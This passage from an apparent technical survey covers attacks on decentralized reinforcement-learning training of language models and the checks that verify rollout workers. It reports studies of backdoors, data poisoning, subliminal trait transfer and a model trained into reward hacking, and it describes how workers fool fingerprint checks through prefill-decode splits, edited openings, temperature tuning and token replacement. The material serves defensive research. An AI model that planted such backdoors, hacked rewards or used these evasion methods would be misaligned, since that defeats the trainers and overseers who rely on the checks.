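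### Whether larger models are vulnerable

These experiments used small models and easy problems. They made only one update from each batch of rollouts, so the usual limit on the probability ratio had no effect. In a system like INTELLECT-2, which made eight updates per round, that limit might slow the learning of an unlikely phrase. The learning rate was also 20 times the one in a later GRPO study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, which may partly explain how quickly the attacks worked. On the other hand, the attackers did not adapt their attacks to evade defenses, including the two tested in the same paper.

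As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a model larger than 3 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in some examples but kept the questions and correct final answers. Most of their tests used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test, solutions to organic chemistry problems contained passing recommendations for a commercial privacy product. The trained model then recommended the product when users asked about online privacy, although no training example had asked about that. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks still rose by 10 to 15% because the altered examples also taught useful reasoning, so a rising score is poor evidence that the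 training data was clean.

This result plausibly carries over to GRPO. For a rollout with a positive advantage, the first update points in the same direction as training the model to imitate that text and differs only in strength. The success rate may not carry over because GRPO, unlike imitation, has a group average that reduces the effect of a poisoned example, and honest workers keep adding new rollouts during training.

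### Biased text from the right model

Chaudhari and colleagues used other models to write the altered reasoning. A trainer can reject such rollouts if it can establish that its own model produced every token. It would still have to guard against text that its model generated under the wrong conditions. For example, a worker could add a private instruction to the prompt, generate the rollout and remove the instruction before submitting it.

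The Alignment Forum post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a similar experiment. Researchers asked a model to solve programming problems under an instruction that encouraged cheating on the tests. They then fine-tuned a model on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed, and it cheated more often than before. One of the researchers said in a discussion of the post that the dataset had only 146 examples, most of which did not look suspicious. About half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The effect varied by model. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often to begin with. The drop in GPT-4.1 was smaller than after ordinary training.

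Sometimes the text shows no visible sign of the bias. In *subliminal learning*, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a hidden preference for an animal and had it produce data for eight unrelated tasks. For all eight tasks, the model trained on that data picked up some of the preference. In the summarization task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but one for giraffes did not.

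It is hard to predict which models are susceptible. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen models, a weaker one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer increased with size among the Qwen models it tested on number sequences, and that paraphrasing the prompts often failed to stop the transfer. All these studies used fine-tuning, and a preference for whales is very different from sabotage. Still, they suggest that reading the rollouts may not be enough to find a bias.

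Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can also pass through scores in GRPO. Their models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a hidden favorite animal scored them. The trained model never saw text from the judge, yet its preference moved toward the same animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, judge, task and animals. The shifts were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

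A rollout worker has no such influence when a fixed program computes the rewards from the answers. But a worker who generates many honest rollouts and submits only some of them is ranking the model's outputs, much as a judge does. The length attack works through this kind of selection. It is an open question whether selection can also pass on a less visible trait.

### Attacks that need other access

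Several other ways to plant a behavior during training require access that a rollout worker normally lacks. Checks on workers do little against them.

**Poisoned prompts.** Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems without changing the reward program. Each prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request would also fail to give the rewarded answer. Training with GRPO then produced a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. With the trigger present, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics gave harmful output in 64% of tests, up from 10% before training. Without the trigger, it behaved about as safely as before.

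The model in training writes all the harmful rollouts in this attack. Honest workers would therefore generate the poisoned rollouts, which would pass every test of whether the right model had run and sampled the text. The defense has to come from how training problems are chosen. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to find. Workers who only answer assigned prompts cannot carry out this attack, but a participant in a Gensyn-style swarm who sends questions to other nodes might be able to.

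**A poisoned starting checkpoint.** In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with two models that had a planted backdoor, which made them send the user's question to an attacker's server in at most 0.2% of cases. The server returned correct answers, so the rare rollouts that used it earned higher rewards, and GRPO on clean data reinforced the behavior. The rate rose to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on other questions. In Qwen3-8B, it stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Training did not amplify a weaker version of the backdoor.

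The server could also influence the model's answers. Lai and colleagues had the server attach a product recommendation to its responses, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen3-8B's rate of mentioning the brand rose from 7% to 68% on held-out questions about 3D printers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation but still learned to contact the server.

A rollout worker cannot choose the starting checkpoint, but it may have an easier way to achieve the second effect. If the model uses tools during a rollout and the tools run on the worker's machine, the worker can control what they return. The model's tokens would then be correctly sampled, but in response to false information. Lai and colleagues did not study this case, but it matters to anyone who wants outsiders to generate rollouts for agents.

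Some decentralized systems split the model into stages and give each participant several layers to run and update. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant with one of four stages can plant a backdoor by gradually adding prepared changes to its own layers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 80% to 6%. The training was again supervised fine-tuning. A rollout worker cannot carry out this attack because it returns text and never updates the trainer's weights. Systems that split the model need checks on the values that stages send one another. *SENTINEL* (2026) tests such checks with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious.

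### Whether later training removes the behavior

Blagoev and colleagues did not test whether the behaviors they planted survive further training on clean data. Experiments with other kinds of poisoning give mixed results.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning and then trained the models on clean human preferences. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the backdoor may have remained. In one set of tests, neither poisoning the fine-tuning data nor poisoning 5% of the later preference data had a lasting effect by itself, but doing both brought the backdoor back. A clean test result after later training may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a second attack. Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO because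 they consider it robust to poisoned preferences when one party runs the training, a condition that training with outside workers does not meet.

How a backdoor is planted also affects whether it survives later training. Ersoy and colleagues found that additional safety training after the attack erased a backdoor inserted all at once, but one inserted gradually still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. Poisoned rollouts also change a model gradually, over many updates, but that similarity alone is weak evidence that their effects would last.

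Lai and colleagues offer a more useful guide, which is that reinforcement learning should amplify behaviors that raise the reward and suppress those that lower it. By that reasoning, later training on arithmetic should correct a model that writes 2 + 2 = 5, since the error leads to wrong answers. A grader that checks only the answer doesn't penalize an irrelevant phrase or an unnecessary import, so more training with the same grader should do little to remove either one.

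## Checking that the right model was run

A model that takes less compute to run can still write plausible text, so a validator needs evidence from inside the computation to tell which model ran. The usual evidence is the *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes at every token before turning them into scores for the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A different model produces a different list, and so does the same model with a different prompt, because each list depends on all the text up to that point.

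Hidden states are too large to send in full. Ong and colleagues give a size of 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, which comes to about 82 megabytes for a 10,000-token rollout. The worker therefore condenses them into the activation fingerprint that it submits with the rollout, and the validator compares the fingerprint with the hidden states from its own prefill. The hard part of the design is setting the margin for numerical drift.

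The worker must also submit the fingerprint before it learns which rollouts the validator will check. Liu (2026) explains why in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, using the example of SVIP, an earlier scheme that requests evidence after the provider has delivered the text. A dishonest provider can then serve everyone from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when asked for evidence. Every attacker Liu tested got past an SVIP-style check this way. INTELLECT-2 and grail avoid the problem because their workers upload a fingerprint with every rollout.

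### How TOPLOC builds a fingerprint

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed. The worker divides its output into blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, it:

1. takes the hidden states from the model's last layer, finds the 128 values furthest from zero and notes their positions;
2. divides each position by a common number, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder, having chosen a modulus that gives all 128 positions different remainders;
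3. finds the polynomial that passes through 128 points, each consisting of a remainder and the value at that position;
4. submits the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and the modulus, which takes another two bytes.

The total is 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the original hidden states.

A simplified example uses only the three largest values. Suppose they are 3, 6 and 4, at positions 8, 16 and 11. With a modulus of 7, each position is replaced by its remainder when divided by 7, which gives 1, 2 and 4. The polynomial x² + 2 equals 3 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2. At x = 4 it equals 18, which leaves a remainder of 4. All the arithmetic uses remainders in this way to keep the numbers small. The worker submits the coefficients 1, 0 and 2, together with the modulus. TOPLOC itself uses a much larger modulus, just small enough for each coefficient to fit in two bytes.

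The validator now looks for the largest values in its own hidden states. If they are also at positions 8, 16 and 11, it puts 1, 2 and 4 into the polynomial and recovers the worker's values, which should be close to its own. If the worker ran a different model, most of the validator's largest values will be at other positions, where the polynomial returns arbitrary numbers. Position 10, for instance, becomes 3, and the polynomial gives 11, or 4 after wrapping around, which is unrelated to the value the worker computed there. The worker never has to send the positions, because the validator gets them from its own hidden states.

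### Why the largest values

A number in bfloat16 has a sign, an *exponent* and a *mantissa*. The exponent identifies the power of two just below the number, and the mantissa gives how far the number lies towards the next power of two, in 128 equal steps. The validator checks whether its exponent for each of the 128 values matches the worker's. Where the exponents match, it computes the mean and median difference between the mantissas. With TOPLOC's settings for bfloat16, it rejects the block if more than 38 exponents differ, the mean difference exceeds 10 steps or the median exceeds 8.

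Large values suit this test because drift hardly changes them. Each entry in a hidden state is a sum of many terms, and the rounding errors are about the same size whether the sum is large or small. An error of 0.05 has no effect on a value of 20, because neighboring bfloat16 numbers in that range are 0.125 apart, but it turns 0.02 into 0.07, which has a different exponent.

Honest machines still produce some different exponents. Drift can swap the 128th largest value with the 129th, so that the two machines pick different positions, or it can push a value across a power of two, changing its exponent. The allowance of 38 mismatches covers such cases, but it is generous, since a block can pass with nearly 30% of its exponents wrong.

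### How TOPLOC performed in tests

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the honest tests, the worker and validator ran the same model but used different GPUs, split the model across GPUs differently, or used different kernels for attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Honest blocks had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while blocks generated from an altered prompt had at least 67. The threshold of 38 lies between the two, closer to the honest side. TOPLOC also detected every substituted model, and Ong and colleagues report no false acceptances or rejections.

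The test with altered prompts is relevant to workers that bias a rollout with a private instruction. TOPLOC detects this if the worker keeps the original fingerprint, but not if the worker computes a new one with the clean prompt.

The 100% figure applies only to the changes that Ong and colleagues tried. Their precision test compared 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, but a worker that wants to save money would use 8 or 4 bits. They acknowledge that TOPLOC may not distinguish FP8, an 8-bit format, from bfloat16, and that it may miss slight fine-tuning. Any change that affects the hidden states less than the drift between honest runs will pass.

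TOPLOC has since handled larger models. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a project in which volunteers generated four million reasoning examples, some of them with DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model too large for most single machines. Machines therefore worked in groups, each holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next. Since the last machine's output depends on all the earlier ones, the validator accepted the whole group's work if the final fingerprint matched. If not, it replayed the computation stage by stage to find the first faulty machine. Prime Intellect reports fewer than one false rejection per 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that TOPLOC rarely rejects honest work on varied hardware, but it doesn't show how many dishonest workers went undetected.

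### The grail proof

The grail network has its own fingerprint, which takes up 4 bytes per token instead of TOPLOC's average of 8. Templar Research describe how the worker computes it:

1. At each token, it takes the 32 values of the hidden state that are furthest from zero.
2. It sorts them into numbered buckets from −15 to 15. The buckets are logarithmic, which means they are wider for larger values, so that small differences caused by drift usually leave a value in the same bucket.
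3. It multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the results. The coefficients come from a shared source of randomness, so the validator can use the same ones.

The validator picks 16 token positions, computes its own sums there and accepts the rollout if each sum is close enough to the worker's. The allowed difference starts at 50 and grows for later tokens, where more drift may have accumulated. A worker that fails is banned for about two hours.

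Templar Research credit this check with "148 bits" of security, meaning that a forger has one chance in 2¹⁴⁸ of guessing all 16 sums. The calculation takes 100 as the largest allowed difference:

- largest possible sum: 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960
- number of possible sums, counting negative ones and zero: 121,921
- sums that the validator accepts at one position: 201
- chance of guessing one sum: 201 ÷ 121,921 ≈ 0.16%
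- chance of guessing all 16: (201 ÷ 121,921)¹⁶ ≈ 1 in 2¹⁴⁸

This calculation assumes that all 121,921 sums are equally likely, but sums near zero are more likely because the coefficients are as often negative as positive, so the 32 products largely cancel. A coefficient drawn evenly from −127 to 127 has a standard deviation of about 74. Even if all 32 values were in the outermost buckets, the standard deviation of the sum would be 15 × 74 × √32, or about 6,250, roughly a tenth of the maximum. A forger who always answers 0 would then be within 100 of the right sum about 1.3% of the time, eight times as often as in the original calculation. For 16 positions, that gives about 100 bits, or about 86 if the bucket numbers are typically around 8. Workers must know the coefficients to compute an honest sum, so a forger who also knows roughly which buckets the model tends to fill could do better still.

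A chance of one in 2⁸⁶ is still negligible, so the correction matters little in practice. The larger problem is that this figure applies only to blind guessing, which no one would use to cheat. A compressed copy of the right model produces sums that are close to correct at all 16 positions, and its errors are related, so a trainer can't calculate its chance of passing by multiplying 16 independent chances. A worker that runs the right model on a fabricated text computes all the sums correctly and passes every time.

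Liu's method gives a more informative limit on forgery. It passes each hidden state through a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts it into a list of features, most of them zero. The provider commits to the 32 strongest features at each token, and the verifier scores them against a library of 1,472. A forger that never runs the model can therefore match only about 2% of the library, and Liu calculates that its error score would be at least 25 times the rejection threshold. This limit follows from how the check is built and doesn't assume that the forger guesses at random. Liu also trained substitute models that need less compute to imitate the right features, which is closer to what a determined cheat would do. The best of them still scored 2.8 times the threshold. The tests covered models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

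Templar Research do not publish a comparable test of the grail proof against compressed models. The proof is probably fairly strict, because moving a single value into the next bucket changes the sum by that value's coefficient, and about 60% of the coefficients are larger than 50, the basic allowance. But honest workers' values will sometimes sit at the edge of a bucket, so honest workers could be rejected for the same reason. Templar Research call false rejections "essentially nonexistent" without giving a count, so anyone reusing these settings on new hardware should measure the rate first.

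### Detecting compressed models

The most tempting substitute for a model is a compressed copy of it. *Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits, so a 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original and usually runs faster. A worker can also keep the original weights and compress the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Both methods change the hidden states only slightly.

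Karvonen and colleagues designed a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR to detect such changes. The worker and validator use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which reduces a hidden state with thousands of entries to perhaps eight numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the entries, so the fingerprint reflects the whole hidden state instead of only its largest values. The validator then measures the distance between the worker's eight numbers and its own. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections of this kind roughly preserve the distances between hidden states, provided that they keep enough numbers.

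Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running the correct model on A100 and H200 GPUs, alone and in sets of four, and measuring how far apart the results from honest machines could be. They then looked for configurations whose distances, averaged over several tokens, fell outside that range.

They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. A stricter version counts only settings that falsely flag less than 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the results were:

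| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache, AUC | 8-bit KV cache, strict AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The strict column is a better guide than the ordinary AUC, which Karvonen and colleagues cite in their summary (above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization from two tokens). When a worker used the wrong random seed, which doesn't affect how the model processes a given text, the ordinary AUC was still about 0.85, while the strict one was close to 0.5. The ordinary AUC was probably inflated because the test compared a mixture of honest hardware with suspects that all used one type of GPU, so a detector could score well by recognizing the hardware. By the strict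 measure, reliable detection takes four tokens for 4-bit weights and 16 or more for an 8-bit cache.

Either number is far smaller than the several thousand tokens in a rollout, so a trainer can set the false alarm rate well below 1%. It will need to do so if it fines workers, because an honest worker may submit thousands of rollouts.

### Why the findings on TOPLOC disagree

Published claims seem to conflict on whether TOPLOC can detect quantization. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, and Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed thresholds, which are meant to suit every model, miss small changes such as quantization.

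The first claim is compatible with the third, because Ong and colleagues did not test 8-bit or 4-bit models. The second is harder to reconcile with the third, and Jaghouar and colleagues give no test results to support it. The problem seems to be the thresholds, not the fingerprint itself. A detector that Karvonen and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest examples recognized 4-bit models from TOPLOC's measurements after only a few tokens. A compressed model probably keeps most of its largest values in the same places, so it stays under the allowance of 38 mismatches but still differs measurably from an honest run. A trainer that uses TOPLOC should therefore set the thresholds for its own model by running honest and compressed copies on the kinds of GPU it expects workers to have.

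With trained detectors on both sides, Activation-DiFR needed less data than TOPLOC to find an 8-bit KV cache at a strict AUC of 0.999:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 worker | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 worker and validator | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 worker and H200 validator | 7.25 | 32 |

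Hardware makes more difference here than the choice of method. Activation-DiFR needed 26 times as much data when an A100 worker was paired with an H200 validator. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a *mixture of experts*, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, and a small amount of drift can change which parts a token goes through. INTELLECT-3 is also a mixture of experts, so mixed hardware is likely to be a problem for checking other large models too. The amount of data is unlikely to be a problem, because even 32 bytes per token comes to only 320 kilobytes for a 10,000-token rollout, and workers already download checkpoints of many gigabytes.

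Software can matter as much as hardware. In a related test that compared chosen tokens instead of hidden states, Karvonen and colleagues found that a popular open-source library running the correct Qwen model differed from their reference about as much as a model with an 8-bit cache did. They left the library out of their honest set. A trainer must also decide which software to accept, and requiring every worker to use the same software allows much tighter thresholds.

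An alternative is to fingerprint the model's probabilities. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method for the company Inference.net in which the worker returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token. The validator recomputes the probabilities at ten positions and tests statistically whether they match the worker's. The passing score was 0.95. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, honest workers scored above 0.999 and a worker using FP8 scored about 0.15. Standard software already reports these probabilities, so workers don't need a modified version.

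Singh also argues that TOPLOC checks only how the model processed the prompt, so it misses a worker that switches to a model that needs less compute to write the answer. In INTELLECT-2, TOPLOC covers the answer as well. The worker can still pass the check by running the right model over the substitute model's text, but this should also work against LOGIC, since the worker would then report the right probabilities.

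### Old checkpoints

A fingerprint should also expose a worker that runs an outdated checkpoint. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) states that the grail proof prevents workers from submitting rollouts from outdated or modified checkpoints. The paper reports no test of this claim, and its main finding gives a reason to doubt it.

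About 99% of the weights in the copy of the model that workers receive stay exactly the same from one training step to the next. The trainer keeps the weights in 32-bit precision, but workers receive them in bfloat16. A bfloat16 weight changes only when the 32-bit value has moved by roughly 1/256 of its size, and a typical reinforcement learning step moves it much less than that. Miahi and Belilovsky found this pattern in five models from three families, with up to 7 billion parameters. Even after eight steps, more than 98% of the weights were unchanged.

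About 1% of weights differ between neighboring checkpoints, and most of those weights probably change by less than 1%. Drift involves rounding errors of a similar relative size throughout the computation, so a fingerprint that tolerates drift may well accept a checkpoint one or several steps old.

A worker running a slightly old checkpoint is not much of a danger, because training tolerates rollouts that are a few steps old. A worker that never updates is riskier. The gap between its checkpoint and the current one grows with every step, so a fingerprint should eventually expose it, but nobody appears to have published how many steps that takes. A trainer can measure this with little compute by comparing its own saved checkpoints with the current one and noting how old a checkpoint must be before the comparison fails. If stale rollouts harm training before the fingerprint exposes them, the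 trainer needs a different check.

Smaller downloads also give workers less reason to skip them. Miahi and Belilovsky used their finding to send grail's workers only the weights that had changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each update from 14 gigabytes to an average of 108 megabytes. A checksum confirmed that the worker had reconstructed the checkpoint exactly, but it does not force a dishonest worker to use the new weights.

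### What a check costs

Computing fingerprints usually slows workers only slightly. In INTELLECT-2, the slowdown was about 1% because workers computed the TOPLOC codes on the CPU while the GPU kept generating. Liu reports a higher figure for TOPLOC, about 8%. The difference may come from how much of the extra work each system runs in parallel with generation. The overhead of Liu's own method fell from 18.5% for a single request to 2.1% for batches of 32.

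How much compute the validator needs is harder to estimate. The figures given earlier were up to 100 times faster than generation for INTELLECT-2 and three to five times the throughput in general. Prime Intellect also reports that a typical check in SYNTHETIC-2 took 25 times less compute than repeating the work. Much of the variation comes from batch size, since rollouts generated together share each reading of the weights.

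A rough calculation for a 32-billion-parameter model on one H200 shows the effect. The GPU can read 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory and perform perhaps 500 trillion operations per second in practice, about half its rated speed. Generation has to read the 62 gigabytes of weights and each rollout's KV cache, which grows to about 2.6 gigabytes by the 10,000th token. Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic.

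| Processing a rollout of 10,000 tokens | GPU time per rollout | Compared with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one rollout at a time | 130 seconds | about 90 times |
| Generating 24 rollouts together | 8 seconds | about 6 times |
| Prefill by the validator | 1.4 seconds | 1 |

The two ratios are close to the highest and lowest published figures. SYNTHETIC-2 falls in between, which is plausible because its network included consumer GPUs with room for only a few rollouts at a time. It also split models across machines connected over the internet, so generation had to wait for the network at every token.

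Which figure to use for planning depends on who provides the worker's GPUs and how efficiently they run. An efficient worker with large batches spends little GPU time on each rollout, so checking takes more GPU time relative to generation. Checking only a few token positions does not save much GPU time, because the model has to process all the earlier text before it can compute the hidden state at a late position. Checking 16 positions, as grail does, or ten, as LOGIC does, mostly reduces the amount of data and the number of comparisons. To save much GPU time, the validator has to skip whole rollouts.

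Prefill takes little compute, which also helps dishonest workers. A worker can generate text with a small model, then run the correct model over the finished text in a prefill and submit a perfect fingerprint. If the small model uses a tenth of the compute of honest work and the prefill uses another fifth, the worker uses 30% of what an honest one does. Workers on grail used this method in its early deployment. It weakens the argument by Karvonen and colleagues that faking a fingerprint is not worthwhile because the worker has to run the correct model anyway. Liu's results support that argument when the correct model runs alongside a substitute, which took 97% as long as honest work, though Liu tested only one set-up.

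## Checking that the tokens were sampled from that model

A language model can process any text, whoever wrote it, so a matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed a rollout, but not that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability", because the validator learns only that the model produces these hidden states when given this text. This limitation matters in training because GRPO learns from the tokens and never uses the hidden states. The validator therefore also has to examine how the worker chose each token.

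### How workers on grail used the gap

Both manipulations that Templar Research encountered in grail's early deployment relied on this gap. In the first, which they call the prefill–decode split, a small model wrote the answer and the right model only ran a prefill over it. Besides the fingerprint, workers had to report the probability of each token they had chosen, but this gave little protection because a worker can copy the correct probabilities from the same prefill.

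In the second case, the worker edited the first few tokens to reveal the solution, and the right model wrote the rest, which was much shorter than usual. Almost every token in such a rollout is correctly sampled given the text before it, but GRPO's updates are strongest on the few edited tokens at the start.

### Looking for improbable tokens

When the right model samples a text, a token with a probability of one in a thousand should appear about once in a thousand opportunities. A smaller model assigns different probabilities, so its text contains more tokens to which the right model gives a very low probability. The validator can look for these tokens with almost no extra computation, because the prefill it runs to check the fingerprint also gives the probability of every token in the rollout.

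INTELLECT-2's validators applied this idea by looking for a cluster of token probabilities near 0. Jaghouar and colleagues expected the probabilities of honestly chosen tokens to peak near 1 and tail off towards 0. They report that a second cluster appears near 0 when a smaller model writes the text and the larger one only runs the prefill.

For grail, Templar Research tried several ways of summarizing the probabilities, but most were too noisy or varied too much from prompt to prompt. The most reliable was the 10th percentile, the value that separates the lowest tenth of the probabilities from the rest. The median also helped in harder cases. The validator applies the test to the whole rollout to detect a substituted model, and again to the opening to detect edits there.

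Templar Research write that large models often produce a second cluster of token probabilities near 0 in their own text. They cite INTELLECT-2's report for this, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe the cluster as a sign of cheating. Sampling settings might explain some of the disagreement, since a higher temperature produces more improbable tokens. Before treating a second cluster as evidence of cheating, a trainer should check whether its own model's honest rollouts have one.

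Templar Research found that honest rollouts sometimes fail the percentile test, so grail bans a worker for low percentiles only when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail in the same window. A failed fingerprint leads to an immediate ban. A worker can still tamper with a small share of its rollouts and stay below the limit for the percentile test.

### What these tests miss

A short insertion barely changes a percentile of the token probabilities. Suppose a worker adds a six-token phrase to a 300-token solution, and the model gives all six tokens a probability near zero. About 30 honest tokens already lie below the 10th percentile, so the phrase only lowers the 10th percentile to roughly where the 8th was before. The test on the opening tokens is better at detecting the phrase if it covers a short window. In a window of 50 tokens, the phrase makes up 12% of the text and pulls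 the 10th percentile down to almost zero, but in a window of 100 it does not. A worker can also avoid that test by putting the phrase in the middle of the rollout.

A worker can also generate text with a small model, use the right model to check it a few tokens at a time, and replace any token with a very low probability. The resulting text has no suspicious cluster of probabilities near 0, although most of the words came from the small model. If anything, its tokens are too probable, so a validator should set an upper limit on probability as well as a lower one.

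Karvonen and colleagues showed that lowering the sampling temperature can also defeat such tests. They measured *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the chosen tokens' probabilities, which is higher when a text contains more improbable tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, honestly generated text averaged about 0.51 and text from a 4-bit copy about 0.56. When they lowered the copy's temperature from 1 to 0.89, it sampled fewer improbable tokens, and detection by cross-entropy fell to near chance.

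The adjusted copy averaged 0.46, which is below the honest figure, and the detector treated only high values as suspicious. A detector that also flagged low values might have caught it. But a worker could presumably still evade that detector by choosing a temperature between 0.89 and 1, which would match the honest average more closely.

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how to train a weaker model to pass statistical tests of a model's identity.

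Collecting more text helps, but the amount needed can be very large. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* gives a method for measuring the difference between two models' text. The number of queries it needs grows with the square of the text's length when only samples are available, but only in proportion to the length when the exact probabilities for each next token are available. Small errors in those probabilities matter more as texts get longer. By the paper's formula, ignoring constants, a relative error of 1% roughly doubles the number of queries at 10,000 tokens, and an error of 3% multiplies it by ten.

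### Why reported probabilities do not close the gap

LOGIC, Singh's method, has workers report the most likely tokens at each position and their probabilities. At the positions it checks, the validator keeps the tokens that appear on both its own list and the worker's and pools their probabilities. It then compares the worker's set with its own using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test returns a value close to 1 when the two sets are nearly identical. In Singh's experiments, a worker that substituted a 1-billion-parameter model for the 3-billion-parameter one scored about 0.006, below the pass mark of 0.95.

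A trainer has to measure the false alarm rate, because it can't be calculated from the pass mark as it could from a conventional significance level. If the worker and validator had drawn independent samples from the same distribution, scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 95% of honest workers would fail. Honest scores are actually close to 1 because the worker and validator compute the same quantities from the same text.

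Singh argues that LOGIC detects workers that generate with a smaller model, but this assumes that the workers report the smaller model's probabilities. A worker that uses the prefill–decode split can report the right model's probabilities instead. LOGIC compares lists of likely tokens and gives no special weight to the token the worker chose.

### Ending a rollout early

Long rollouts take more compute, so a worker has a reason to cut them short. INTELLECT-2 accepted a rollout only if it reached the maximum length or ended with the *stop token*, which marks the end of an answer. If it ended with the stop token, the right model also had to give that token a probability above 0.1. Without this condition, a worker could end a rollout early by adding a stop token anywhere. grail has a similar rule, but Templar Research require only that the probability be "consistent with the model".

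The 0.1 threshold rejects some honest rollouts. If a model gives the stop token a probability of 5% at some point, it will stop there one time in twenty, and the rule will reject each of those rollouts as cheating. If an answer has four such points before its natural end, the chance that an honest rollout stops at one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The share would be close to zero for a model whose stop probability is almost always near 0 or 1.

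Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how often this happened in INTELLECT-2. A trainer can measure its own rate by generating rollouts on its own machines and counting the stop tokens below the threshold. If 1% of honest rollouts fail and the trainer judges whole groups of 16, about 15% of honest groups will contain at least one failure. Discarding these rollouts also changes the training data, because the model never learns from answers, good or bad, that end in an unlikely way. Where penalties are heavy, it would be safer to treat these failures as soft evidence, as grail does for its percentiles.

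The rule also lets a dishonest worker end some outputs early. Where the stop token has a probability of 11%, honest sampling continues 89% of the time, but the worker can stop every time. It can also insert a final answer, after which the model will probably give the stop token a high probability.

### Sampling with a shared seed

All these tests check whether a rollout looks like something the model might write. With a shared seed, the verifier can run a much stricter test, checking whether the worker submitted the tokens that the model would have chosen with that seed.

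Most software for running language models picks tokens by the *Gumbel-Max* method. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the model's score. It then picks the token with the largest total. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the right probability. The seed determines all the random numbers, so a validator with the same seed can regenerate them.

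Karvonen and colleagues based a check called Token-DiFR on this. The validator runs the finished rollout through its own copy of the model in one prefill and adds the seeded noise to the logits at each position. The token with the largest total is the one the validator would have picked. The Token-DiFR score is that total minus the total for the token the worker submitted, so it is zero when the two tokens match.

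For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the temperature is 1:

| Token | Model's score | Seeded noise | Total | Token-DiFR score if the worker submits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

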